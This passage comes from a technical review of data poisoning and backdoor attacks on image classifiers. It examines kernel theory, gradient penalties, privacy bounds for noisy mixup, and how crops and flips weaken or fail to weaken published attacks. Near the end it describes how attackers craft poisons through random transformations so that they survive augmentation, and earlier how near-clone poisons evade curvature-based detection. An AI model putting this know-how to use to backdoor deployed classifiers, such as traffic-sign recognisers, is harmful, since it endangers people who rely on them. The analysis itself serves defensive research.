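Dividing the numerator and denominator by $n$ shows that, for a fixed $\lambda$, $m$ and $n$ matter only through the poisoned share $m/n$. This is hard to reconcile with Schwarzschild and colleagues' finding that the same share gives different success rates on data sets of different sizes, although developers may regularise large and small data sets differently.

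A bigger weakness is the assumption about clean images. A stop sign with a small patch on it still looks much like a stop sign, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the effect of the poisons. Suppose that 5,000 clean stop signs sit at a single point whose similarity to the poisons is 0.9, and that the trigger point coincides with the poisons. In the full regression, a triggered stop sign then scores $-0.89$ before any poisoning. Fifty poisons raise the score by 0.31 instead of the predicted 0.50, so the model still classifies it as a stop sign. Five hundred raise it by 1.26 instead of the predicted 0.91, because the false label is almost 2 away from the score that the clean images produce.

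### Poisons that leave little curvature

A defender might look for a backdoor by measuring how sharply the loss curves as an image's pixels change. The input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, describes this curvature. If the loss curves far more in one direction in pixel space than in the others, that direction may reveal the trigger's pattern.

Granziol works out the size of this spike for what the paper calls the exponential kernel (more often known as the Gaussian kernel):

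$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),\qquad \text{spike}=\|\nabla_x f(x_0)\|^2=\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,\big(\Delta f(x_0)\big)^2$$

In the near-clone regime, the distance $r$ from the trigger point to the poisons is much smaller than the length scale $\ell$, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The poisons increase the score most at $\zeta$, so a trigger point close to $\zeta$ gets almost the maximum increase, but the slope of the increase there is almost zero.

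With $\ell=1$ and 50 poisons, a trigger point at $r=1$ moves by 0.30 and has a spike of 0.092. At $r=0.1$ the shift grows to 0.50 while the spike falls to 0.0025. If the clean data produce a background curvature of 0.01, the spike at $r=1$ exceeds this once there are ten poisons, while the spike at $r=0.1$ stays below it however many poisons the attacker adds. A linear kernel has no such regime, because its slope does not flatten out near the poisons.

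Granziol calls near-clone attacks "provably spectrally undetectable", which is too strong. The squared slope comes from only one of the two terms in the Hessian. With half the squared error as the loss, the entry for any two pixel values $p$ and $q$ is

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial p\,\partial q}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial p}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial q}+(f-y)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial p\,\partial q}$$

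The second term does not vanish at the summit, where the slope is zero but the curvature is not. In the example at $r=0.1$, the loss measured against the attacker's label, without the clean images, has a total curvature of about 0.25 in every direction. A search for a single direction that stands out would find nothing there, but a test of the overall level of curvature might find something.

It is also unclear how closely real poisons match the near-clone assumption. A stop sign and a yield sign with the same patch are far apart in pixels, so Granziol argues that they are close in feature space, where trained networks tend to group images with the same label. In a CIFAR-10 network with 1% poisoning, triggered images from the nine other classes had mean features 1.1 to 1.8 units from the target class's mean, compared with 5.1 to 6.2 units for the same classes without the trigger. These distances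 support the clustering claim, but Granziol did not measure how the remaining spread affects the theory. The argument also has some tension, because a network brings features together by learning them, whereas the infinitely wide network's kernel stays fixed throughout training. And once the kernel compares features instead of pixels, the spike also depends on how strongly the feature layers amplify small pixel changes, so closeness in feature space alone does not make the spike small.

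### A penalty on steep slopes

The defence that Granziol proposes adds the squared slope of the loss to the training objective, with a strength $\kappa$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x,\theta),y)\big]+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(F(x,\theta),y)\big\|^2$$

The gradient here is with respect to the pixels, so the penalty discourages a classifier whose loss jumps when a few pixels change. With a linear kernel, the penalty amounts to a larger ridge term. For example, doubling $c$ from 50 to 100 cuts the shift caused by 50 poisons from 0.50 to 0.33.

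The penalty also worsens the fit to the clean data. Granziol proves that in kernel regression a larger $\kappa$ always increases the training error and lowers the effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent patterns that the model can follow. The paper concludes that no defence can eliminate poisoning without worsening this fit, but the theorem covers only this one penalty.

A second theorem shows how quickly the protection develops under certain conditions, with the model's sensitivity along a pixel direction shrinking at least as fast as $e^{-2\kappa a t}$, where $t$ is training time and $a$ is a positive constant. But the proof accounts only for the penalty's effect on training. It omits the effect of the poisoned labels, which can increase the sensitivity again, so it doesn't establish which effect is larger.

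Granziol also argues that the penalty lengthens $\ell$ and so makes the near-clone condition harder to meet. This looks backwards. If $r=0.5$ and $\ell$ grows from 1 to 2, the ratio $r/\ell$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, deeper into the near-clone regime, and the factor $r^2/\ell^4$ falls sixteenfold. Any poison that still worked would be harder to spot. A longer length scale can still help the victim by letting more distant clean images influence the score at the trigger point, but the model leaves out that influence.

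### Adding transformations to the kernel model

None of Granziol's theorems covers augmentation, although the paper's network experiments do. Other work on kernels fills part of the gap. Li and colleagues prove that regression on every flipped or shifted copy of the training images gives the same predictions as regression on the originals with an averaged kernel,

$$\bar{k}(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_g\,k(g(x),x')$$

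provided that the transformations $g$ form a group (horizontal flips do, and so do shifts that wrap around at the edges) and that transforming both images leaves their similarity unchanged. Their theorem has no ridge term, but the same symmetry argument works with one if $\lambda$ stays fixed, because making four copies of each image also makes $n\lambda$ four times larger.

The following calculation combines this averaging with Granziol's formula. It is an illustration and not a published result. Suppose augmentation turns each poison into four equally common versions, each at distance $d$ from the other three, and that the trigger point coincides with the untransformed version. Both $k_0$ and $k_\zeta$ then become

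$$\bar{k}=\tfrac{1}{4}\big(1+3e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}\big)$$

With $c=50$ as before, the shift at the trigger point is as follows.

| Versions of each poison | 5 poisons | 50 poisons | 500 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, exactly at the trigger point | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Four, $0.5\ell$ apart | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Four, $2\ell$ apart | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Three, $2\ell$ apart and $2\ell$ from the trigger point | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

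Small movements barely reduce the poisons' effect. Large ones remove 63% of the effect of five poisons but only 14% of the effect of 500, because the averaging reduces both the numerator and the denominator of the formula. With enough poisons, the model learns the false label for every version, including the one at the trigger point. In the last row, the untransformed version never appears in training, so the shift stays below 0.32 for any number of poisons. That row is an extreme case, since real crops that differ by one pixel nearly coincide.

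The averaging argument also implies that some augmentation should make no difference. Many modern networks end by averaging their features over all positions in the image. Li and colleagues show that this step has the same effect on the kernel as training on every wrap-around shift. In the model, adding such shifts when training these networks changes nothing for the poison or the clean images, while flips can still have an effect. Actual crops differ from wrap-around shifts because they cut off edges and add blank borders.

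*A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (Dao, Gu and colleagues, 2018) approximates the effect of augmentation for transformations that do not form a group. To first order, augmentation again averages the features of each image's versions. To second order, it adds a penalty on the variance of the classifier's output across those versions. For small changes, this variance is roughly the squared slope in the directions in which augmentation moves the image, so augmentation acts like a partial version of Granziol's penalty. Random pixel noise moves an image in every direction and so penalises slope in all of them. Shifts and flips don't add a patch to a clean image, so a classifier can give the same answer for every shifted copy and still react strongly to the patch. On this reasoning, standard augmentation should do little against a trigger that survives cropping.

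### A privacy theorem for mixing with noise

Differential privacy limits how much one record can influence the outcome of a random procedure. A procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $U$ of outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in U]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in U]$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, it is hard to tell from the outcome whether a particular record was in the data. This also limits a poisoner, because one image barely changes the probability of any outcome, including a misread stop sign. A classifier trained on a privately released data set has the same guarantee.

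In their 2021 paper, Borgnia and colleagues apply this idea to mixup. They started from InstaHide, a scheme that mixed images and then multiplied them by random masks, whose privacy claims other researchers had quickly broken. They replace the masks with Laplace noise, a random amount on each value whose probability falls off exponentially with its size. From $n$ images they draw $k$ at random, average them, and add noise of scale $\sigma$. (The letter $k$ now counts the images in a mixture.) If no two images are more than 1 apart when one adds up the absolute differences of all their values, then releasing $T$ such mixtures is $\varepsilon$-differentially private with

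$$\varepsilon=T\max\{A,B\}\le\frac{T}{k\sigma}$$

$$A=\log\!\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}+\frac{k}{n}e^{1/(k\sigma)}\Big),\qquad B=\log\frac{n}{n-k+k\,e^{-1/(k\sigma)}}$$

The proof compares the mixtures with and without one particular image. A mixture contains that image with probability $k/n$. Swapping the image for another moves the average by at most $1/k$, which changes the probability density by a factor of at most $e^{1/(k\sigma)}$.

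Borgnia and colleagues claim that $k$-way mixing makes the guarantee at least $k$ times stronger. With $n=T=50{,}000$ and $\sigma=1$, $A$ is the larger of the two terms, and the values of $\varepsilon$ are these:

| | $k=1$ | $k=4$ | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact expression | 1.718 | 1.136 | 1.5 times |
| Loose bound $T/(k\sigma)$ | 50,000 | 12,500 | 4 times |

At this noise level, only the loose bound shows the fourfold gain. Four-way mixing cuts each image's weight to a quarter, but it also puts each image into four times as many mixtures, and the two effects largely cancel. As $k$ grows, the exact value approaches 1, so mixing cannot improve it by more than a factor of 1.72. At lower noise, below about $\sigma=0.35$, the exact gain from four-way mixing exceeds four.

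The paper's own baseline, which adds noise once to each image without mixing, gives $\varepsilon=1/\sigma$. In this example that is 1, which is better than 1.136. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so $A$ is at least $1/(n\sigma)$. When $T=n$, the theorem's $\varepsilon$ is therefore at least $1/\sigma$ for any $k$ and $\sigma$. The theorem does not establish a gain over noise alone, although the actual privacy of the mixtures could be better than it guarantees.

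Setting $T=n$ also assumes a single fixed set of mixtures, but ordinary mixup draws new ones in every epoch. Training in the paper's gradient-matching tests lasts 40 epochs, which raises 1.136 to about 45.

Bao, Pittaluga and colleagues (2023), in *DP-Mix*, found a similar problem with a method that adds noise to the training gradients instead of the images. Mixing each image with another (mixup) lets one image affect two terms in the sum of gradients, so the noise must double to keep the same privacy guarantee. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8$, accuracy was 72.5% with ordinary private training and 50.1% with mixup. They instead mixed only altered copies of the same image, optionally with synthetic pictures. Mixing copies of a single image preserves privacy, but it would not dilute a poison with clean images.

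### What the guarantee is worth against 500 poisons

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, supply the step from privacy to poisoning. They give the attacker a cost that the attack tries to push down, such as the probability that the trained model still reads the stop sign correctly. If $J(D)$ is the expected cost with clean data and the attacker alters $m$ records to produce $D'$, then for any cost that is never negative

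$$J(D')\ge e^{-m\varepsilon}J(D)$$

For 500 poisons and $\varepsilon=1.136$, the factor is $e^{-568}$, or about $10^{-247}$. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the model classifies the sign correctly with a probability above zero, which gives the victim no useful protection. With the loose value of $\varepsilon=12{,}500$, the exponent is −6.25 million.

A companion inequality works better for small attacks. It caps the attack's success probability at $e^{m\varepsilon}$ times the probability that a clean model makes the desired mistake. (Borgnia and colleagues print it with the sign of the exponent reversed.) If the clean probability is 1%, one poison can raise it to at most 3.1% and four poisons to at most 94%. From the fifth poison on, the cap exceeds 100%, and the gradient-matching attacks that Borgnia and colleagues tested used 500 poisons.

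Even these figures assume that images are at most 1 apart. A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ values, so on a scale from 0 to 1, an all-black and an all-white image are 3,072 apart. Meeting the assumption for every possible image requires dividing all values by 3,072. Noise of scale 1 is then 3,072 times the full range of a pixel, which is too much noise to train a useful classifier.

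The largest noise level that Borgnia and colleagues tried was 32/255. At half that level, 16/255, the rescaled $\sigma$ is 1/48,960, and four-way mixing gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 610 million. Two photographs differ by less than an all-black and an all-white image do, but even a diameter a hundred times smaller would leave $\varepsilon$ too large for a useful guarantee. The experiments also added noise only to the images, while a mislabelled poison acts through its label too.

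Ma and colleagues had already noticed that privacy seemed to protect better in practice than their bound predicts. Borgnia and colleagues attribute such gaps to the guarantee being for the worst case, which real attacks rarely reach. The protection may instead come from something other than privacy. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, call the bound loose and found that settings besides the noise strongly influenced whether private training stopped a backdoor. For example, the voting threshold had a large effect in a method where many models trained on separate parts of the data vote on labels.

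Borgnia and colleagues say that their theorem predicts the success of mixup with noise "surprisingly well". It matches the direction of the measurements, since both $\varepsilon$ and the measured attack success tend to fall as the victim mixes more images or adds more noise. But mixing also dilutes each poison with clean images, which is enough to predict its effect without any privacy theory. The theorem does not explain how large the measured protection is, because at realistic noise levels it is consistent with every attack succeeding. The kernel model comes closer to an explanation, because it identifies a mechanism and makes the testable prediction that transformations should weaken an attack with few poisons much more than one with many. But it cannot predict the size of the effect until someone measures $c$, $\ell$ and the distances between transformed poisons in a real network.

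## The same attack with and without flips and crops

The most direct way to measure how augmentation affects an attack is to run the attack on two models that differ only in whether they were trained with augmentation. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues came close to this with four attacks on CIFAR-10, running 100 trials for each combination of attack and training method.

### Four older attacks

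They first rebuilt each attack roughly as its inventors had tested it, without augmentation:

- For feature collision, the attacker makes 50 poisons, and the victim fine-tunes every layer of a variant of AlexNet on the full training set.
- For the convex polytope attack, the attacker hides five poisons among 500 images, and the victim retrains only the final layer of an 18-layer network, ResNet-18.
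- For the clean-label backdoor, the attacker makes 500 poisons with a 3-by-3 patch in the lower right corner, and the victim trains a small network from scratch.
- For the hidden-trigger backdoor, the attacker makes 800 poisons that don't show the trigger, and the victim retrains the final layer of another AlexNet variant. The trigger is an 8-by-8 patch that appears only at test time.

Every trial, even for the backdoors, tests whether the victim misclassifies a single target image as the attacker intended. Schwarzschild and colleagues then added random crops, horizontal flips and normalisation, which rescales the pixel values to a standard average and spread. They also switched some victims from Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, to stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum.

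| Attack | Baseline success | With augmentation, Adam | With augmentation, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% ± 2.7 | 42% ± 4.9 | 51% ± 5.0 |
| Convex polytope | 88% ± 3.3 | 37% ± 4.8 | 12% ± 3.3 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% ± 3.5 | not tested | 1% ± 5.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% ± 4.6 | not tested | 11% ± 3.1 |

The margins are one standard error. When fewer than five trials succeed or fail, the paper computes the error as if the true rate were 50%, so one success in 100 trials is reported as "1% ± 5.0". An exact 95% interval for that result runs from just above zero to about 5.4%.

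The main text reports a 19.09% success rate for the convex polytope attack with augmentation and SGD, but the appendix reports 12%. The two numbers probably come from different runs, since 19.09% is not a possible result from 100 trials but matches 21 successes in 110. By either figure, the attack's success rate fell by more than three quarters.

The victims gave up nothing for this protection. Augmentation raised ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from 87.1% to 95.0%.

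### What else changed

These drops are too large to be chance, but augmentation was not always the only difference between the columns.

Normalisation is probably a minor problem. The convex polytope and hidden-trigger baselines already used it, so it cannot explain why their success rates fell. It was new for feature collision, but it hardly changed the classifier. Without augmentation, the AlexNet variant scored 74.0% on clean images before normalisation and 74.5% after.

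The change of optimiser matters more. Adding augmentation while keeping Adam cut feature collision's success rate by 50 points. Switching to SGD then raised it from 42% to 51%. That difference is only 1.3 standard errors, so it is weak evidence of any effect, and it is in the opposite direction to the paper's claim that SGD makes models much harder to poison. The convex polytope attack fits the claim better, since its success rate fell by 51 points with augmentation under Adam and by another 25 under SGD. The paper's list of pre-trained networks contains no ResNet-18 trained with Adam, so it is unclear at which stage the optimiser changed. Nobody ran either attack with SGD and no augmentation, so the table cannot show the effect of SGD alone.

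The hidden-trigger backdoor gives the cleanest comparison because, as far as the listed settings show, its victim models all used normalisation and SGD and differed only in augmentation. With flips and crops, the attack's success rate fell by 58 percentage points, about ten times the standard error of the difference.

The reason the attacks' success rate fell is less clear. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe adding augmentation to the pre-training of each network, and in three of the four attacks pre-training ends before the victim network is trained on any poisons. If the fine-tuning that followed used no crops, the poisons in those three attacks were never shifted or cut up, and the attacks would have failed because augmentation during pre-training had produced a different feature space.

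A network that has learned to give the same answer for shifted and mirrored copies of a picture may react less to small pixel changes, which would keep a feature-collision poison from getting close enough to the features it is meant to match. Augmentation also made the networks more accurate (the hidden-trigger victim's accuracy rose from 77.4% to 84.3%), and a target that the network classifies confidently is harder to push across a decision boundary. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not vary the two stages separately, so their results don't show how much of the drop in attack success comes from better features and how much from cropped poisons.

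These results don't support the kernel model's prediction that augmentation hurts small attacks more than large ones. Under SGD, the convex polytope attack, with 5 poisons, lost 86% of its success; feature collision, with 50, lost 45%; the clean-label backdoor, with 500, lost 99%; and the hidden-trigger backdoor, with 800, lost 84%. But this comparison is a poor test of the prediction, because the attacks differ in many ways besides the number of poisons.

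Other ordinary changes reduced the attacks' success as much as augmentation did. Replacing AlexNet with ResNet-18 cut feature collision's success rate from 92% to 4%. Lowering the perturbation bound from 16/255 to 8/255 cut the clean-label backdoor's success rate from 86% to 10%. These attacks worked in the conditions their inventors had chosen and tended to fail in others, so a large drop under augmentation is partly a sign that the attack is fragile.

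### Why a corner patch fails

The clean-label backdoor is the only one of the four attacks in which the victim trains from scratch, so the crops and flips presumably acted on the poisons themselves. Its success also dropped the most, and simple counting explains part of the drop.

The paper does not give the width of the border around the picture. With the common 4 pixels, the corner patch stays whole in 25 of the 81 crops, and flips move it to the lower left in half of those. The patch is whole and on its usual side in

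$$\frac{25}{162}\approx 15\%$$

of all versions. For 500 poisons, an average epoch looks like this:

| What the victim sees | Poisons per epoch |
|---|---|
| Whole patch, lower right | 77 |
| Whole patch, mirrored to the lower left | 77 |
| Part of the patch | 148 |
| No patch | 198 |

Losing most of the intact patches could stop the attack, because its success rises steeply with the number of poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested different numbers of poisons without augmentation, keeping the poisoned share at 1%. The backdoor succeeded in 4% of trials with 200 poisons, 30% with 300, 68% with 400 and 92% with 500. If only whole patches counted, augmentation would leave the attacker with 154 poisons, fewer than the 200 that succeeded in only 4% of trials.

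But Turner and colleagues passed 70% with only 75 poisoned images in their own setting, so a shortage of whole patches can't be the full explanation.

The views without a patch probably also reduce what the network learns about the trigger from the views that have one. In views without a patch, the network has to fit the label from the altered picture alone, so training raises the picture's own evidence $e$ instead of the trigger's contribution $r$. If $e$ climbs from $-3$ to $+3$ in this way, the push on $r$ from a view with the patch, $1-p$, drops from 0.95 to 0.05 at $r=0$, because the network can already fit the label without the trigger.

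In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Turner and his co-authors attacked the frog class using a patch in either one corner or all four corners of the image. The two versions worked about equally well when the victim model was trained without augmentation. When it was trained with flips and random crops of 2 pixels, the one-corner patch became "essentially ineffective", while the four-corner version worked better than before.

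If the 2 pixels are the width of the border, there are 25 possible crops, and the patch stays whole in nine of them. With flips, it is whole and on its usual side in 18% of versions, close to the 15% above. Every crop keeps at least one of the patch's nine pixels, so cutting off part of the patch, mirroring it and disturbing the pixel changes around it are evidently enough to make the attack fail.

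The hidden-trigger backdoor puts no patch in the training images, so its success rate must have fallen from 69% to 11% for another reason, such as the change in the feature space.

### A trigger that crops never touch

Granziol reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion. In his experiments, standard augmentation does not stop a backdoor by itself, but it helps considerably when training also penalises steep input gradients (the earlier penalty with strength $\kappa$). The victims are 110-layer networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The trigger is a small L of three white pixels, and every picture that carries it also gets a false label.

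In a real poisoning attack, the attacker stamps the trigger on a picture and publishes it, and the victim crops it later. Granziol's published code instead crops and flips a clean picture, then stamps the L at a fixed place near the upper right corner. The trigger is therefore whole, unmirrored and in the same position every time, as it will be at test time. The crops and flips vary the background behind it, which may even help the network learn that only the L matters.

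The code also decides at random, each time it loads a picture, whether to poison it. Granziol calls this the stochastic variant and describes it as an attacker inside the training pipeline. With a 2% poisoning rate and 90 epochs, a picture from outside the attacker's class has an 84% chance of appearing at least once with the trigger and the false label. In nearly all the other epochs, it appears with the correct label and no trigger. The network can hardly fit both labels by memorising the picture, and the L is the only reliable difference between the two versions. An attacker who can only put files on the internet cannot make a picture change between epochs in this way. Granziol also ran a version with a fixed set of poisoned pictures, but without augmentation.

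The published results may not have come from this code. The text describes crops of 28 by 28 pixels, while the code adds a 4-pixel border and cuts out 32 by 32. Granziol also reports that, with augmentation, the L sometimes appears in the wrong place when he computes the direction in which the loss has the greatest curvature. Crops that moved the trigger would explain this more easily than code that always stamped it in one spot, although a convolutional network might respond to the same shape elsewhere.

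For this trigger, the order may matter less than it would for a corner patch. The L sits three pixels in from the edges. If the victim had cropped after the stamping, with a 4-pixel border, it would have stayed whole in 64 of the 81 crops:

| Trigger | Whole if stamped before cropping | Whole if stamped after cropping |
|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 patch in the corner | 31% of versions | 100% |
| Granziol's L, three pixels from the edges | 79% of versions | 100% |

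Flips would still have mirrored the trigger half the time, but most poisoned pictures would have kept a complete trigger, and the false labels would have forced the network to use it. Granziol tested a different kind of attack, under conditions that suited the attacker, so his result does not contradict the collapse of the clean-label backdoor.

His numbers for the combined defence come without trial counts or error bars. All the victims in this table augment, and 2% of their pictures are poisoned:

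| Penalty strength $\kappa$ | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

With the strongest penalty and 90 epochs of training, the backdoor almost disappears. Training the same victim for 450 epochs raises its accuracy by about 4 points, to about 79%, but also raises attack success to 70.7%. The victim with the middle penalty had almost the same accuracy and attack success after 90 epochs, so longer training improves the trade-off between accuracy and safety by little, if at all, despite Granziol's claim that it helps. The paper describes these networks as "immune to data poisoning", which doesn't fit the results in its table.

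### Altering the picture at test time

A victim can also transform pictures when using the classifier rather than during training. Xu, Yang and colleagues tried this against ten backdoors on CIFAR-10 in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025). Before classifying each test picture, they blurred it, compressed it as a JPEG, shifted its colours, reduced its colour depth to 5 bits (which they call shrinking) or applied a random affine transformation, which can shift, rotate or stretch the picture.

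The table gives attack success for four of the ten backdoors and the average for all ten. Blended overlays a second picture on the whole image, and WaNet warps the image slightly. In GCB, which Xu and colleagues propose, the attacker finds a feature that some training pictures already have, such as a colour cast, and gives those pictures false labels without altering the pictures themselves.

| Backdoor | No change | Blur | JPEG | 5-bit colour | Affine |
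|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 73.8% | 3.3% | 50.8% | 40.7% | 49.8% |
| Blended | 94.1% | 2.6% | 66.3% | 85.5% | 82.3% |
| WaNet | 72.0% | 58.7% | 50.6% | 1.2% | 19.8% |
| GCB | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all ten | 84.8% | 35.5% | 54.2% | 69.2% | 71.2% |

Affine changes, the closest of these to random crops, lowered the average by only 14 points. Blur weakened the backdoors far more, but it also cut the classifiers' clean accuracy from above 90% to between 18% and 47%.

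The CIFAR-100 results are hard to trust because a blur of fixed strength should affect similar classifiers similarly. Instead, it barely changed clean accuracy for five of the nine attacks (70.2% for BadNets, against 70.7% without blur) and cut it to 25% or less for three others.

Changing images only at test time also differs from augmentation, which changes them during training. A network that has only seen an upright, unshifted trigger may miss a rotated one, but it could have learned to recognise shifted and rotated copies if it had trained on them. WaNet's fall to 19.8% may therefore overstate the effect of augmentation. Xu and colleagues applied the changes during training too, but only to GCB, which still succeeded 100% of the time with affine changes. This is expected because GCB adds no pattern that a crop could break, and its colour cast remains after any shift.

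For targeted attacks, Schwarzschild and colleagues had tried an even simpler change, mirroring the target picture at test time. The success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%, and that of the convex polytope attack fell from 88% to 40%. The attacker had prepared for one exact image, and its mirror image has a different feature vector.

### Attacks that succeed against augmenting victims

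Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran a benchmark in which every victim augments, poisoned pictures included, and no pixel changes by more than 8/255. There is no version without augmentation to compare it with, but it does show which attacks can work under these conditions. These are the success rates when the attacker knows the frozen feature layers, and when the victim trains from scratch:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, frozen features | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, frozen features | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
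|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 1.3% | 49% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 0.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 2.3% | 100% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | 26% | not tested | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 1.0% | 3% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 2.7% | 3% | 0% |

Each number comes from 100 trials per network, except those in the last column, which come from 25. The appendix gives somewhat lower rates for several attacks in the first column (such as 16% for feature collision and 2% for the hidden trigger), but the top attacks rank in the same order.

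Bullseye polytope does well with frozen features even though the victim crops the poisoned images, probably because of the margin it leaves around the target. On CIFAR-10, gradient matching is the only attack with much success when the victim trains from scratch, and its rate varies by network, from 45% on ResNet-18 to 8% on VGG11.

More recent numbers are worse for the victim. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, a paper about detecting poisons, first measured seven clean-label attacks with no defence in place. For the three targeted attacks they ran 20 trials at each perturbation bound, with 500 poisons on CIFAR-10:

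| Attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 22/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Bullseye polytope | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Gradient matching | 75% | 95% | 100% |

Han and colleagues follow the benchmark's training settings for these attacks, which implies crops and flips. The accuracy of the gradient-matching victims supports this. These ResNet-18 networks, trained from scratch, score about 95% on clean pictures, as the networks trained with augmentation did in 2021. Without augmentation, the same architecture reached only 87%. It is less clear whether the poisons in the other two attacks were cropped during fine-tuning.

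Schwarzschild and colleagues measured a 45% success rate for gradient matching in 100 trials, while Han and colleagues measured 75% in 20 trials with the same architecture, bound and number of poisons. The gap is almost three standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, and neither paper gives another reason.

Han and colleagues state that the victims of the four backdoors use random crops and flips. The attacker poisons 500 pictures, all with correct labels, and the researchers test each trained network on 9,000 triggered pictures from other classes. Narcissus optimises a trigger that covers the whole picture, while Wicked Oddities keeps an ordinary trigger and selects which pictures to put it on. Averaged over ten runs, the success rate is 91.2% for Narcissus and, for Wicked Oddities, 89.7% with a patch, 93.8% with a blended picture and 93.7% with a wave pattern.

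The patch version succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 1% for the older clean-label backdoor against augmenting victims with the same number of poisons. An attack that uses correct labels and a patch can evidently still work when the victim augments. Han and colleagues did not run the same attacks without augmentation, so their results can't show how much the crops reduced the success rate, or whether the choice of pictures or the position of the patch explains the gap between the two attacks.

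### Which attacks lose most

The clean-label backdoor with a small patch in one corner had the largest measured drop in success, and two sets of experiments support this. The attack needs the patch and the surrounding pixel changes to survive together. When they don't, the network can fit the picture another way because its label is correct. Attacks that aim at an exact position in feature space had the next largest drops. Feature collision and the convex polytope attack lost more than half their success with the optimiser unchanged. The hidden-trigger backdoor lost more than four fifths, though better pre-trained features may account for some of that drop.

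Standard augmentation probably weakens triggers on mislabelled images much less, if the triggers sit away from the edge or cover the whole image. The evidence for this is weaker, because Granziol's code shielded the trigger from the crops and most of Xu and colleagues' tests changed images only after training. For bullseye polytope and gradient matching, the benchmark and the 2026 results show that augmentation often fails to stop the attacks, but do not measure how much it weakens them.

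## Attacks built for victims that augment their data

Flips and crops defeated several older attacks, which their inventors had mostly tested on victims who did not augment their data. By 2020 researchers were designing poisons specifically for classifiers trained with augmentation, including traffic-sign recognisers. An attacker who can only publish pictures, and has no control over the victim's augmentation code, can still optimise the poison to work on average over random transformations. A backdoor attacker can also choose a trigger that flips and crops barely change.

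### Crafting through the transformations

Geiping and colleagues build the transformations into gradient matching, the attack in which the poisons' combined gradient imitates that of the mislabelled target image. Write $A_j$ for a random shift, crop and possible flip of poisoned image $j$. In effect, the attacker minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{A}\left[1-\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}}),\ \sum_{j=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(A_j(x_j+\Delta_j),\theta),y_j\big)\Big)\right]$$

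over the pixel changes $\Delta_j$. The transformations apply only to the poisons, because the victim will classify the target image as it is.

The attacker starts with a network trained on clean images and adds small random changes to the base images. At every step, the program draws a new shift, crop and possible flip for each poisoned image, resamples the result to the original size, and measures how much the two gradients differ in direction. It then computes how each original pixel affects this difference, changes the pixels slightly to reduce it, and trims any change that exceeds the bound. Geiping and colleagues run this for 250 steps from each of eight random starts and keep the set of poisons with the smallest difference.

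Resampling needs pixel values at positions between the old pixels, and bilinear interpolation supplies them as weighted averages of the nearest ones. Suppose a transformation moves a row of pixels $u$ to the right by 2.3 places. The new pixel at position $i$ is

$$z_i=0.7\,u_{i-2}+0.3\,u_{i-3}$$

This is a weighted sum, so the program can differentiate through it. If raising $z_i$ by one level would lower the attacker's loss by 10 units, the program assigns 7 units to $u_{i-2}$ and 3 to $u_{i-3}$. Without this step, the attacker would know how to improve the shifted copy but not which pixels to change in the picture that goes online.

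Interpolation also weakens fine detail. Changes of +16 and −16 on alternate pixels cancel out after a shift of half a pixel, while a change of +16 across a block ten pixels wide is almost unchanged. Poisons crafted through such shifts should therefore tend to have broader patterns that don't depend on exact alignment.

Geiping and colleagues tested the effect on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons (1% of the training set) and changes of up to 16/255. They measured each rate over ten target images, training eight new victim models for each image.

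| Attacker crafts through transformations | Victim augments | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% |
| No | Yes | 32.5% ± 12.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 91.25% ± 6.1 |

The margins are one standard error. The gain of 59 points in the last row is more than four times the standard error of the difference, so ten targets are enough to show that the step works, but too few to measure its effect precisely. Shifts, crops and flips are so common that an attacker can easily guess that the victim uses them.

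Poison crafted against eight networks at once, without transformations, succeeded 78.75% of the time. The table lists the victims in that test as not augmenting their data, which is probably a misprint. The caption describes the transformations as a low-compute replacement for the eight networks, a comparison that makes sense only if both kinds of poison were tested on victims that augment their data. It would also be odd for eight networks to do worse than one against victims that don't augment, since one network succeeded 100% of the time against them.

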